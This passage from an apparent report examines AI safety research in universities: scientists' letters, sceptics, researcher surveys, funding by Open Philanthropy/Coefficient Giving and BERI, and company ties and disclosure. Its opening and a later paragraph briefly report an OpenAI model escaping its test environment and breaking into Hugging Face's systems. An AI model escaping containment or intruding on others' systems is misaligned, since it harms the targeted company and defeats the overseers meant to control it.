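Five days later, more than 400 scientists called for an international body to set standards for keeping AI systems contained during tests. Companies would have to report every containment failure to this body, and the reports would eventually become public. The letter responded to an incident earlier in the year, so readers can judge the proposal without relying on forecasts. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.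 David Lie, a professor at Toronto, said the signatories drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and security, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

### Academics who dispute extreme risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who built the agent leaderboard, are among the best-known sceptics. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI with electricity and argued that inventors may move quickly, but businesses and hospitals take decades to reorganise around a new technology, which gives society time to adapt. They would put more effort into resilience, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks, than into preventing the spread of powerful models.

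The rapid spread of chatbots is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that asking a chatbot for advice is very different from letting it run a hospital.

In 2024 they also argued that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of millions of journeys, but nobody has comparable records of AI causing extinction, or an established theory for calculating the risk. This is a strong objection to precise figures, but it applies equally to very low ones. A government that ignored all such estimates would still have to decide how many precautions to take.

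LeCun, a professor at New York University who was also Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, dismissed fears that AI would take over the world. He, Hinton and Bengio won the same prize for related work, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain their disagreement. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the 2026 international report and Kapoor was one of its writers, so sceptics had a chance to influence it.

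### Surveys of AI researchers

Open letters can't show what share of researchers hold a view, because nobody counts the people who chose not to sign. Surveys at least have a known number of invitations. In 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. They asked different groups of respondents slightly different questions about the worst outcomes:

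| What respondents estimated the probability of | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction, so the third probability should be no higher than the first. But its median was twice as high, perhaps because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

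Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

The low response rate is another problem, because people who worry about AI may have been more or less likely than others to reply. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take extreme risks seriously, but its 5% figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk.

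### Academics and lab staff on automated AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers in August and September 2025 what would happen if AI could do AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25: seven from frontier labs, four who had left such labs, nine academics, three from other companies and two from nonprofits.

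Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make every other danger arrive sooner. Most of the frontier-lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce the rare ideas that change a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise them in advance.

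Lab staff thought academics were sceptical because they hadn't seen how quickly the technology was improving, and one suspected that academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. Academics said that decades of broken promises had made their field sceptical, and that colleagues might treat anyone who talked about an "intelligence explosion" as a crackpot. Sceptics added that the labs have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a lab, which may explain part of the divide.

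These explanations are compatible, and the study can't show which matters most. The sample was small and not random. Seven participants came from a search for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. The proportion who were worried may therefore be much higher than in the field as a whole. Five of the nine academics were doctoral students. Field alone identified the themes in the interviews, and Claude, a model made by one of the labs under discussion, sorted participants' positions for the charts.

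Field and colleagues also give inconsistent counts in one place. In their summary, they say that 17 of the 25 expected the most capable research systems to be kept increasingly for internal use by companies or governments. In their results, they report that only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such systems internal.

### Independence and forecasting

Professors with permanent posts can criticise a company without losing their salaries, which gives them an advantage over the company's own staff. But they can have other interests, such as paid work for a company, a nonprofit that needs donations or a reputation built on one side of the argument. Krueger campaigns for a pause, and Narayanan has written a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Either would find it awkward to change his mind, though both have explained their reasoning in enough detail for others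 to check.

Lab staff are often the best-informed witnesses because they can see models that the public can't, but they are also often the least independent. Their testimony is most persuasive when it goes against their employer's interests. After Coxon resigned, important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Former lab staff such as Duvenaud have some inside knowledge and more freedom to speak, but their knowledge soon goes out of date.

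Even an independent expert may be a poor forecaster. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them at reading scans within about five years. He was right that the technology would improve quickly, but hospitals still needed radiologists. Predicting that need also required knowledge of medical law, hospital budgets and the work radiologists do besides reading scans.

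AI researchers find out within days or weeks whether an experiment has worked, so they can learn from their mistakes. They don't get this feedback when they predict how governments will respond to AI or whether humanity will survive it. Bengio's history also suggests that knowing the technology doesn't protect people from wishful thinking. In his October letter, he wrote that he had played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

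## Grant records and who pays for university safety research

A permanent post pays a professor's salary, but not for doctoral students, engineers or computing. The professor has to raise money for those, and the funders may influence what the group studies. Grant records are the best evidence of who pays, although they leave out a lot.

### Grants, gifts and overheads

Under a sponsored grant, the university agrees on a budget with the funder and later reports its results and spending. A professor can move gift money from a failed project to a promising one, as long as both fit the donor's stated purpose.

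Universities add overheads to grants to pay for buildings, libraries and administrators. The overhead rate is a percentage of the research costs, not of the whole award. At a rate of 50%, research costing $1 million needs an award of $1.5 million, so overheads take a third of the total. Universities often exempt some costs, such as tuition, and usually charge much less on gifts.

Overheads can greatly reduce the number of students a group can afford. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley $1,111,000 over three years to fund students, or about $370,000 a year. If a student costs $80,000 a year in pay, benefits and tuition, a plausible round figure for a leading American university, the grant would support four or five students without overheads. A 50% overhead charge on all of these costs would raise the cost per student to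 $120,000, so the grant would support only three.

Funders and universities don't always use the same word for a payment. According to Russell's *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (2023), gifts from independent donors support the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), but Open Philanthropy calls its two largest payments to the centre grants. The larger was for $11,955,246. About $8 million of that would have been left for research at a 50% overhead rate, and all of it if the payment was a gift with no overhead charge. The word "grant" in a funder's database therefore doesn't reliably show how much money reached the researchers.

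### How CHAI raised its money

In 2016 Stuart Russell estimated that a new centre at Berkeley could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year, and later about $7 million a year. He already had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from DARPA, a US defence research agency. Most of this money was already committed or soon would be, and he didn't plan to announce a centre without much more funding.

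That August, Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Its staff thought a centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and might persuade some to make a career of it. They also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish the subject within mainstream AI research. Philanthropists who had succeeded in building other fields had often funded new academic centres. Russell was another reason for the grant, because the staff knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI.

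Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give the centre substantial support soon. Russell had applied to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition for such grants was strong. The NSF was unlikely to decide before spring 2017, and Open Philanthropy chose the size of its grant without waiting for that decision.

The foundation also published its staff's forecast, which gave a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation. Recording a forecast makes it harder for a funder to redefine success later. But the foundation chose the advisers, so outsiders couldn't check the part about reputation. CHAI could reach $2 million a year only by raising more money from other donors or by using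 up the grant early.

Open Philanthropy said the 2021 grant of $11,955,246, also over five years, was for expanding research and student training. It came to about $2.4 million a year, more than double the earlier rate but about a third of the $7 million that Russell thought the centre could use. The table lists Open Philanthropy's main payments for CHAI, including those to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the charity that employs Russell's assistant.

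| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Starting the centre |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Contractors for CHAI and BERI's own staff |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | Researchers and other support |
| 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Expanding research and training |
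| February 2022 | BERI | $1,126,160 | Computing and a part-time administrator |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $1,050,000 | Interns |

The payments total about $21 million. BERI received a sixth of that, so anyone who searched only for grants to the university would miss it.

After 2021, Open Philanthropy's payments were smaller and had narrower purposes. It gave $500,000 over two years for interns' stipends, software and computing, then raised the amount to $1,050,000 in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*. Around 2020, CHAI usually took about seven interns a year, according to Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, some of whom had technical jobs and wanted to move into safety research.

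Other money went to individual professors at Berkeley. Anca Dragan's lab received a $775,000 gift from Open Philanthropy in February 2025, according to the foundation's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. Steinhardt's lab received about $2.6 million over three years to buy computing. These payments couldn't replace CHAI's core five-year grant, which ends in 2026.

CHAI has relied much less on government money. In October 2022, six years after CHAI opened, the NSF paid for a weekend workshop at which 51 people worked on a research agenda for AI systems with provable guarantees. Russell describes it as the centre's first government-funded workshop. CHAI names its sponsors as Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a research institute within the University of California.

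### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and support nonprofits

BERI is a support nonprofit, an independent charity that hires staff, buys equipment or runs programmes for university groups. Andrew Critch, a CHAI researcher, founded it in 2017, and it has offered its services to university groups for free, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

In its first major funding proposal, BERI (2017) argued that a small charity could hire faster than a university. It could try several contractors on short projects, typically for two months, before offering one a longer job, and it had few restrictions on what it could pay for. Open Philanthropy's staff had a similar impression, writing in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* that universities often found it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative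 help.

University groups also need outside staff for work that does little for a young researcher who needs to publish papers, such as turning research code into reliable software or reproducing another team's results. This work can save a whole group a lot of time, and an engineer who plans to work in industry may be glad to do it.

BERI began with small tasks for CHAI. CHAI held its first workshop outside working hours and at short notice, when university staff weren't available, so BERI hired an event coordinator. A student who had been looking after CHAI's website handed it over to BERI's web developer, who usually made changes the same day. In 2019, Open Philanthropy paid for BERI to hire machine learning engineers, because professors and students had convinced the foundation that engineers could help CHAI make more progress. BERI also hired researchers to work with CHAI, and in 2022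 it began setting up a computing cluster for the centre.

BERI asked for $403,890 for its first 18 months of work with CHAI, and Open Philanthropy granted the full amount. The budget had $241,400 for contractors and $162,490 for BERI's own operations, equivalent to an overhead rate of 67%. Some of that overhead was the cost of starting a charity, and the rate would fall as BERI took on more groups. BERI's main advantage over a university was speed, though the evidence for this comes largely from its own proposal, which quotes a grateful student and a Berkeley staff member.

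BERI now works far beyond Berkeley. Open Philanthropy has paid it $30,000 to support Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT and $35,000 to support the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. BERI also acts as a fiscal sponsor, meaning a project without its own charity can operate as part of BERI and receive donations through it. On one web page, BERI reports spending over $33 million since 2017 and gives two different counts of the groups and projects it has helped, more than 150 and more than 115.

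A support nonprofit can also create problems for a university group. Its staff may do essential work for a professor who doesn't employ them, and they may leave if the nonprofit loses a donor. A group that used BERI to avoid its university's bureaucracy was relying indirectly on a few wealthy people. As of July 2022, BERI had received over $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum.

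### Other philanthropic and government programmes

The Future of Life Institute paid for AI safety research before CHAI existed. According to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, it gave $7 million to 37 projects in 2015, an average of about $190,000 each, and announced a $25 million programme in 2021. It has also given BERI $365,000 for its work with CHAI, according to Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

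Schmidt Sciences supports university professors through its $10 million programme on AI safety science, but it also funds nonprofits. In 2025 it was one of several backers of FAR.AI, an independent research organisation. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments that year (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026), more than three times the budget of the whole Schmidt Sciences programme.

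Governments have made some of the largest awards to universities, such as the NSF's $9 million for Northeastern's service for studying large models and Britain's £60 million for SOFAIR and BOLD. The British government's AI Security Institute also leads the Alignment Project, in which governments, research organisations and philanthropists jointly fund alignment research. In February 2026 the Canadian research organisation CIFAR added four projects led by professors, two at Toronto and two at Alberta. Each project receives $165,000 (probably Canadian dollars) for a year, with a possible second year, as well as computing and expert advice.

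Brooks puts CIFAR's commitment at $1 million. Four awards total $660,000 for one year or $1.32 million for two, so the $1 million may cover a second year for only some projects, or it may include other costs.

The Canadian grants are small, but they can bring in researchers from other fields. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at Toronto, plans to generate physics data from known rules so he can check what a model has learned from it. Bei Jiang at Alberta will apply statistical methods for very rare events to language models. A model that fails once in a million conversations would probably pass an ordinary test of a few thousand, but could still fail many times a day with enough users. Jiang's colleague Linglong Kong will study whether further training can reliably correct a model that starts misbehaving after release, according to Amii (2026), Alberta's AI institute.

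### Coefficient Giving and the $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's programme is far larger than any of these. The funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

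Coefficient Giving doesn't say how much of this goes to universities, but the largest recent grants it describes went elsewhere. The biggest was $160 million for Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate as a way to supervise AI. Irving's team opened Resolution in June 2026 and announced the grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

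Resolution is guaranteed $108 million of the $160 million grant. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The guaranteed part alone is about six times the combined value of CHAI's two five-year grants.

The table compares some of the foundation's other grants by average annual value. The Waterloo award is from December 2025, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

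| Recipient | Type | Total | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors at Waterloo and Carleton | University | $412,500 | 2 | $0.2 million |
| Steinhardt's students | University | $1,111,000 | 3 | $0.4 million |
| CHAI, 2021 grant | University | $11,955,246 | 5 | $2.4 million |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | $68 million | 3 | $23 million |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Over $70 million | 2 | Over $35 million |

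The comparison is a little unfair to the foundation, because a university already pays its professors and owns its buildings, while a nonprofit has to pay for everything. CHAI's grant also predates the foundation's rapid growth. But these differences probably don't explain why Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, receives over nine times as much a year as CHAI did.

Speed and pay are more likely reasons. Resolution's founders contrast their plans with research at "academic speed" and offer salaries well above what universities usually pay. They want a large team of leading researchers working closely together, with plenty of computing power. A professor would find it hard to build such a team from doctoral students who each need a separate thesis, and couldn't easily raise their pay above the university's scale.

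Coefficient Giving also tries to make grants quickly, because its staff think AI could transform the world within a few years. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman waited 12 days for approval of $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The foundation's new programme, Project Tailwind, looks for people who want to start ambitious projects, and the foundation thinks many of them now work at frontier labs.

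Universities could still benefit from this money. Resolution will pass on a small part of its grant to outside researchers, and any new nonprofit needs people with research training, which universities provide. But a foundation that plans for the next few years has less reason to pay for a doctorate that ends in 2031.

### Dependence on one funder

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest funder in the field. Longterm Wiki puts the foundation's share at about 60% of external funding for AI safety, though this is a rough figure from an automatically compiled website. Most of the foundation's money comes from the couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

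A funder this large can influence what researchers study without telling them what to conclude, because they notice which subjects attract money and write their proposals to match. The foundation finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications, according to the *Bulletin*, so a good idea may go unfunded if the staff don't know its author. Only two people approve a typical grant, so the field can easily neglect subjects they overlook. The NSF, by contrast, asks outside scientists to review proposals.

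CHAI's history supports the foundation's side. Without its money in 2016, the centre would probably have started much later or not at all. Outside review would have taken longer, and reviewers might have been wary of an unfamiliar subject. The foundation has since paid for quite different kinds of university research, including Russell's theory, Steinhardt's experiments and the conceptual work at Carnegie Mellon. One of its teams works on the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while others spread their grants across shorter and longer timescales.

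Variety of method is only a partial answer, because the same staff still decide which risks matter most. A professor who thinks AI will develop slowly, or that discrimination by current systems is more urgent, would probably have to look elsewhere for money. The grant records show that the foundation greatly increased the amount of safety research at Berkeley, but not whether it narrowed that research, because they don't show what the same professors would have studied with other money. A comparison with rejected applicants would help, but the foundation doesn't publish their names.

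New donors may soon reduce this dependence. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects people made rich by AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices. For example, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, which depends on funding from Coefficient Giving, to help investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

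Several rich donors would protect researchers if one donor lost interest, but not if they all lost money at the same time. Donors whose wealth depended on AI companies might also be reluctant to fund research that could hurt those companies. Government grants would avoid both problems, though they are slower and depend on politics.

### What grant databases miss

The amounts of some payments are not public. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes an entry for research on AI safety and computational complexity at the University of Texas at Austin but leaves the amount and date blank. CoRe Safe AI's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* mentions Coefficient Giving's funding of the Carnegie Mellon centre without giving an amount.

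Amounts can also change after an award. The foundation more than doubled its grant for CHAI's interns and revised the 2021 grant to the centre in April 2024, so an old copy of the database would give the wrong totals. An award is a promise to pay, so some of the money may never arrive. Resolution, for instance, could miss the targets it must meet to receive its last $52 million.

The same grant can appear under several names. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's own foundation, made the 2022 grant for CHAI's computing on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and both organizations list it. Adding the two lists together would count that grant twice, and Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving makes the mistake easier to make.

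BERI publishes a donor's name only with permission, according to BERI's *Transparency*. Grantable lists $4.8 million that BERI received through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2023, with the purpose given only as "Public Safety". Community foundations often pass on money for individual donors, so the record shows which organisation made the payment but not who decided to make it.

Databases also omit most of what universities contribute, including professors' salaries, offices and teaching. In continental Europe, where governments pay the basic costs of many institutes, a list of project grants would make a well-supported group look poor. The longer descriptions of grants aren't fully independent either, because staff at Berkeley and BERI reviewed Open Philanthropy's accounts of its grants to them before publication. That probably made the accounts more accurate, but it also gave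 the recipients a chance to object to anything embarrassing.

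## Company gifts, dual appointments and disclosure

Grant databases miss much of what AI companies give to university groups. Some companies make gifts or offer free use of their models. Others give professors dual appointments, in which the professor also works for, advises or helps govern the company, or spends a leave from the university there. The table shows how much control each kind of tie usually gives the company, though contracts vary.

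| Tie | What the company decides | What it doesn't normally decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | Who gets the money and whether to give again | How the group spends it or what it publishes |
| Sponsored project | The question, the budget and sometimes the study design | The results, though a contract may let it delay publication |
| Student fellowship | Which lab to support and whether to renew | Whether the student earns the degree |
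| Free model access | Which models and data to share, on what terms and for how long | What researchers conclude about the models |
| Consulting | The professor's tasks, pay and duty of secrecy | The professor's other research |
| Leave of absence | The professor's work and publications at the company | Whether the professor returns to the university |
| Board seat | Whether to offer the seat | How the professor votes |
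| Professor's own firm | Its products and what it pays the professor | What the professor studies at the university |

### Money, fellowships and access

In July 2026, Microsoft gave the NYU Alignment Research Group $25,000 and membership in the company's External Red Team Alliance. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft's red team leads the alliance, which includes universities on six continents, according to NYU. The gift is unrestricted, so Microsoft can't use it to make the group study particular products or change a paper. Microsoft could decide not to give again, but losing such a small sum would do the group little harm. Microsoft also gains a respected academic partner, whatever the group finds.

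A fellowship can give a company more influence over one person. Mace AI, a Miami company that attacks businesses' AI agents to find weaknesses, is funding a doctoral student to work on interpretability and safety in Chirag Agarwal's lab at the University of Virginia, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026). Greg Frank, Mace AI's co-founder, says leading universities produce ideas the company couldn't come up with alone. That is a good reason to leave the student free to explore. But the gift covers only the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. A doctorate takes much longer, so a student who needed the renewal might hesitate to publish something the company would dislike.

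Joint projects can give a company control over the research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration in which Meta let academics study its social media data, but every experimental design needed the company's approval. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

Free access creates a different kind of dependence, because the company can withdraw it. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. In AI, free access usually means credits for using a company's models. Stanford CRFM thanks Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others for credits. It also rates several of these companies in its Foundation Model Transparency Index, and they could in principle end their support after a bad score.

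The scores show no obvious favouritism. OpenAI is on the undated list of supporters but got a low score in 2025, while the two highest scorers, IBM and Writer, aren't on it. Companies' disclosures about access are patchy. Five of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed that they gave credits to outside researchers, according to Wan and colleagues, but only Amazon and IBM gave figures for users with special access.

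### Professors with company posts

Sam Bowman, who is on leave from NYU, leads a research group on alignment and AI welfare at Anthropic, according to the MATS page *Sam Bowman*. NYU's announcement of the Microsoft gift still named him as a leader of the NYU group but gave only his university title, without mentioning his job at another AI company.

Roger Grosse is both an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a member of Anthropic's alignment science team. In both jobs he studies the influence of training data, so outsiders may find it hard to tell which job an idea came from.

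Anca Dragan is an associate professor at Berkeley and also directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The Center for Human-Compatible AI lists her Berkeley post but not her Google one. Other entries on the same page are years out of date, so the omission is more likely due to neglect than concealment.

Zico Kolter has the most varied set of posts. He heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, sits on OpenAI's board, co-founded the security company Gray Swan and is its chief technical adviser, and has a post at the engineering company Bosch. OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment to the board that August, and he was still chairing its safety and security committee in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

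Gray Swan tests models made by OpenAI and its rivals, so Kolter has an interest in both the tester and a company it tests. In Gray Swan's public competition on hijacking AI agents, an Anthropic model resisted best, which is some evidence that the results didn't favour OpenAI. Readers need to know about both of Kolter's posts to take his interests into account.

Percy Liang directs the Stanford centre, according to Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang*, and co-founded Together AI and Simile AI, according to the speaker's biography in his *Marin* (2026). Together AI has given the centre computing. The gift could save the centre money without affecting its findings, but Liang would have a financial interest in any study that compared Together AI with its competitors.

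### How common the ties are

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors for whom this could be determined, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from these companies. Including company-funded doctoral or postdoctoral work, internships and other jobs raised the share to 125 of 148 professors (84%).

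The 52% figure excludes 118 professors whose funding was unknown. The true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had received company money, to 73%, if all of them had.

Abdalla and Abdalla were especially worried about professors who had published on the ethics of AI, of whom 19 of 33 (58%) had received direct funding. The share among all AI professors was also 58% (48 of 83), so the data aren't evidence that companies singled out ethics researchers. The count also predates ChatGPT and covers four elite universities, which aren't typical of the rest.

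Newer studies count papers with company ties. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looks for authors with company affiliations in natural language processing research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searches papers from ten AI conferences for acknowledgements of company funding. Outside AI, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) traces the industry ties of authors published in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and related journals.

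| Study | Sample | Tie counted | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | 149 computer science professors | A grant or award at any time | 52% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 language-processing papers, 2000–2024 | An author with a company affiliation | 28% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers at ten AI conferences, 2018–2022 | Company funding acknowledged in the paper | 10% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) | 295 papers on social media | Recent funding, joint work or employment | 49% |

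The shares differ partly because the studies use different definitions. A professor who received a company award years ago would count in the first study, but the award might never appear in a paper's acknowledgements. Bosten and Kleinberg count every paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest, even if the company had no stake in the result.

Public records also miss a lot of funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of journal editors and found that public data included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. None of the four studies separates AI safety from other research, so they can't show how common company ties are among safety groups.

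### Whether ties bias research

Company money can bias a field even if every researcher is honest. The argument has five steps, some of which have much better evidence than others:

1. Researchers need things that companies control. This is well documented in AI safety, where companies provide models, money and jobs.
2. Companies benefit from some findings more than others. A high failure rate could hurt sales, for example. But AI companies also want safer products, so they have a reason to pay for research that finds flaws.
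3. Companies choose researchers whose subjects or methods suit them, or researchers adapt to attract support. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that companies' own research on AI governance has a different focus from that of universities. It concentrates on alignment and testing before release and neglects later problems such as bias, according to Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. This shows what companies prefer to study themselves, but not how they choose academics to support.
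4. The support changes what the field as a whole studies or finds. The evidence for this comes from other fields, because none of the four studies compares the findings of funded and unfunded AI safety researchers.
5. Readers can't allow for the bias because they don't know about the ties. There is some evidence of this in AI policy. Five of the 17 authors of one policy article had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). One was a vice-president at Meta.

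An example shows how the third step could lead to the fourth. Suppose 50 researchers test safeguards with demanding attacks, another 50 use easy ones, and each publishes one study a year. If a company pays the second group enough to double its output, two-thirds of the studies will use easy attacks. The safeguards will look stronger, though nobody has changed their methods or reported a false result.

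Small decisions about method can matter as much as the choice of researcher. In one Meta collaboration, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The result had a p-value of 0.015 but was not significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. Meta used a more lenient threshold in another study, on the benefits of its platform, and the voting result would have been significant under that threshold. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give this as an example of how a company could make harms look less certain than benefits. Safety researchers face similar choices, such as how many attempts to allow an attacker and what to count as a harmful answer.

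The studies of technology companies take their strongest evidence of bias from medicine and tobacco. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis in which nutrition studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as independent ones to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. Tobacco companies funded a lot of good science, but most of it was unrelated to the effects of smoking on health. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that the companies' lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive.

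Lawsuits later produced documents that revealed the tobacco companies' motives. Abdalla and Abdalla have no comparable documents from technology companies, so they don't claim that those companies set out to distort research. They also accept that the comparison is imperfect, since many people think technology has done more good than harm.

Research on social media is a closer comparison. Researchers with company ties wrote an unusually large share of the papers on why people share misinformation, and an unusually small share of those on how platforms behave. This fits the fear that companies direct attention towards users and away from their products. Another possible explanation is that researchers interested in users were more likely to seek company data.

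Company ties don't prevent all unwelcome results in AI safety. The study that broke 12 published defences against hostile inputs had authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It isn't a strong test of independence, though, because a company might object much more strongly to a paper about a flaw in its own product. Kolter's attack on OpenAI's models is also weak evidence of independence, since he published it a year before joining the company's board.

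### What researchers gain

Some safety research is impossible without a company's help. Grosse's work with Anthropic on the influence of training examples, for instance, needed access to a model and its data. Companies also see how millions of people use their products. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), specialists in AI safety and ethics doubted the rigour and neutrality of company research but valued companies' data and skilled researchers. One thought companies doing risky research should adopt more academic methods.

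A dual appointment can also give a professor influence that no paper could. Kolter's committee has the authority to stop OpenAI from releasing a system it considers unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). If it used that power well, it could prevent harm directly. Judging how much influence Kolter has actually had would require evidence that the committee delayed or changed a release.

Professors can keep some of these benefits while taking less company money. One policy manager at a nonprofit research organisation told the interviewers that the manager's reason for funding student fellowships at universities was that universities offered ethical oversight and neutrality. Such a fellowship could pay a student to study a company's product without making the student depend on that company for income, but it wouldn't provide access to private data.

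### Disclosure rules

Conferences can require much less disclosure from authors than journals do. In February 2025, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs leading conferences on language processing, did not require authors to provide a conflict-of-interest statement, according to Bosten and Kleinberg. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a statement or a checkbox to the submission form.

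*Nature* asks authors about ties from the previous three years, *PNAS* from the previous four and *Science* from the previous five. An author whose company grant ended three and a half years earlier would have to declare it to *PNAS* and *Science* but not to *Nature*.

University disclosure rules are usually meant to manage conflicts of interest. A professor typically reports outside work and income to the university, which can then limit the work or keep the professor out of certain decisions. This can help with conflicts that would never appear in a journal's disclosures, such as a professor assigning students to a project that benefits the professor's own firm. But the report doesn't help a paper's readers if the university keeps it private.

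Rules also fail when authors don't follow them. In the social media study, 49% of papers had ties that the journals' rules covered, but readers could identify a company link in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt that most of these authors meant to hide anything. Some acknowledged company funding in a paper but still declared no competing interests, probably because they thought the money was irrelevant. Journals could catch many such cases by asking specifically about funding, data access and past collaborations, and by checking the answers.

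Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure isn't enough and favour ending most financial ties, or at least cutting them back severely. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject complete separation because academics would lose access to data and a way to put their findings into practice. In AI safety, a ban would also rule out posts like Kolter's and Grosse's. Researchers would lose much less under full disclosure, which would also give them the data to test whether groups with company ties reach different conclusions.

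## Surveys of computing power and access to models

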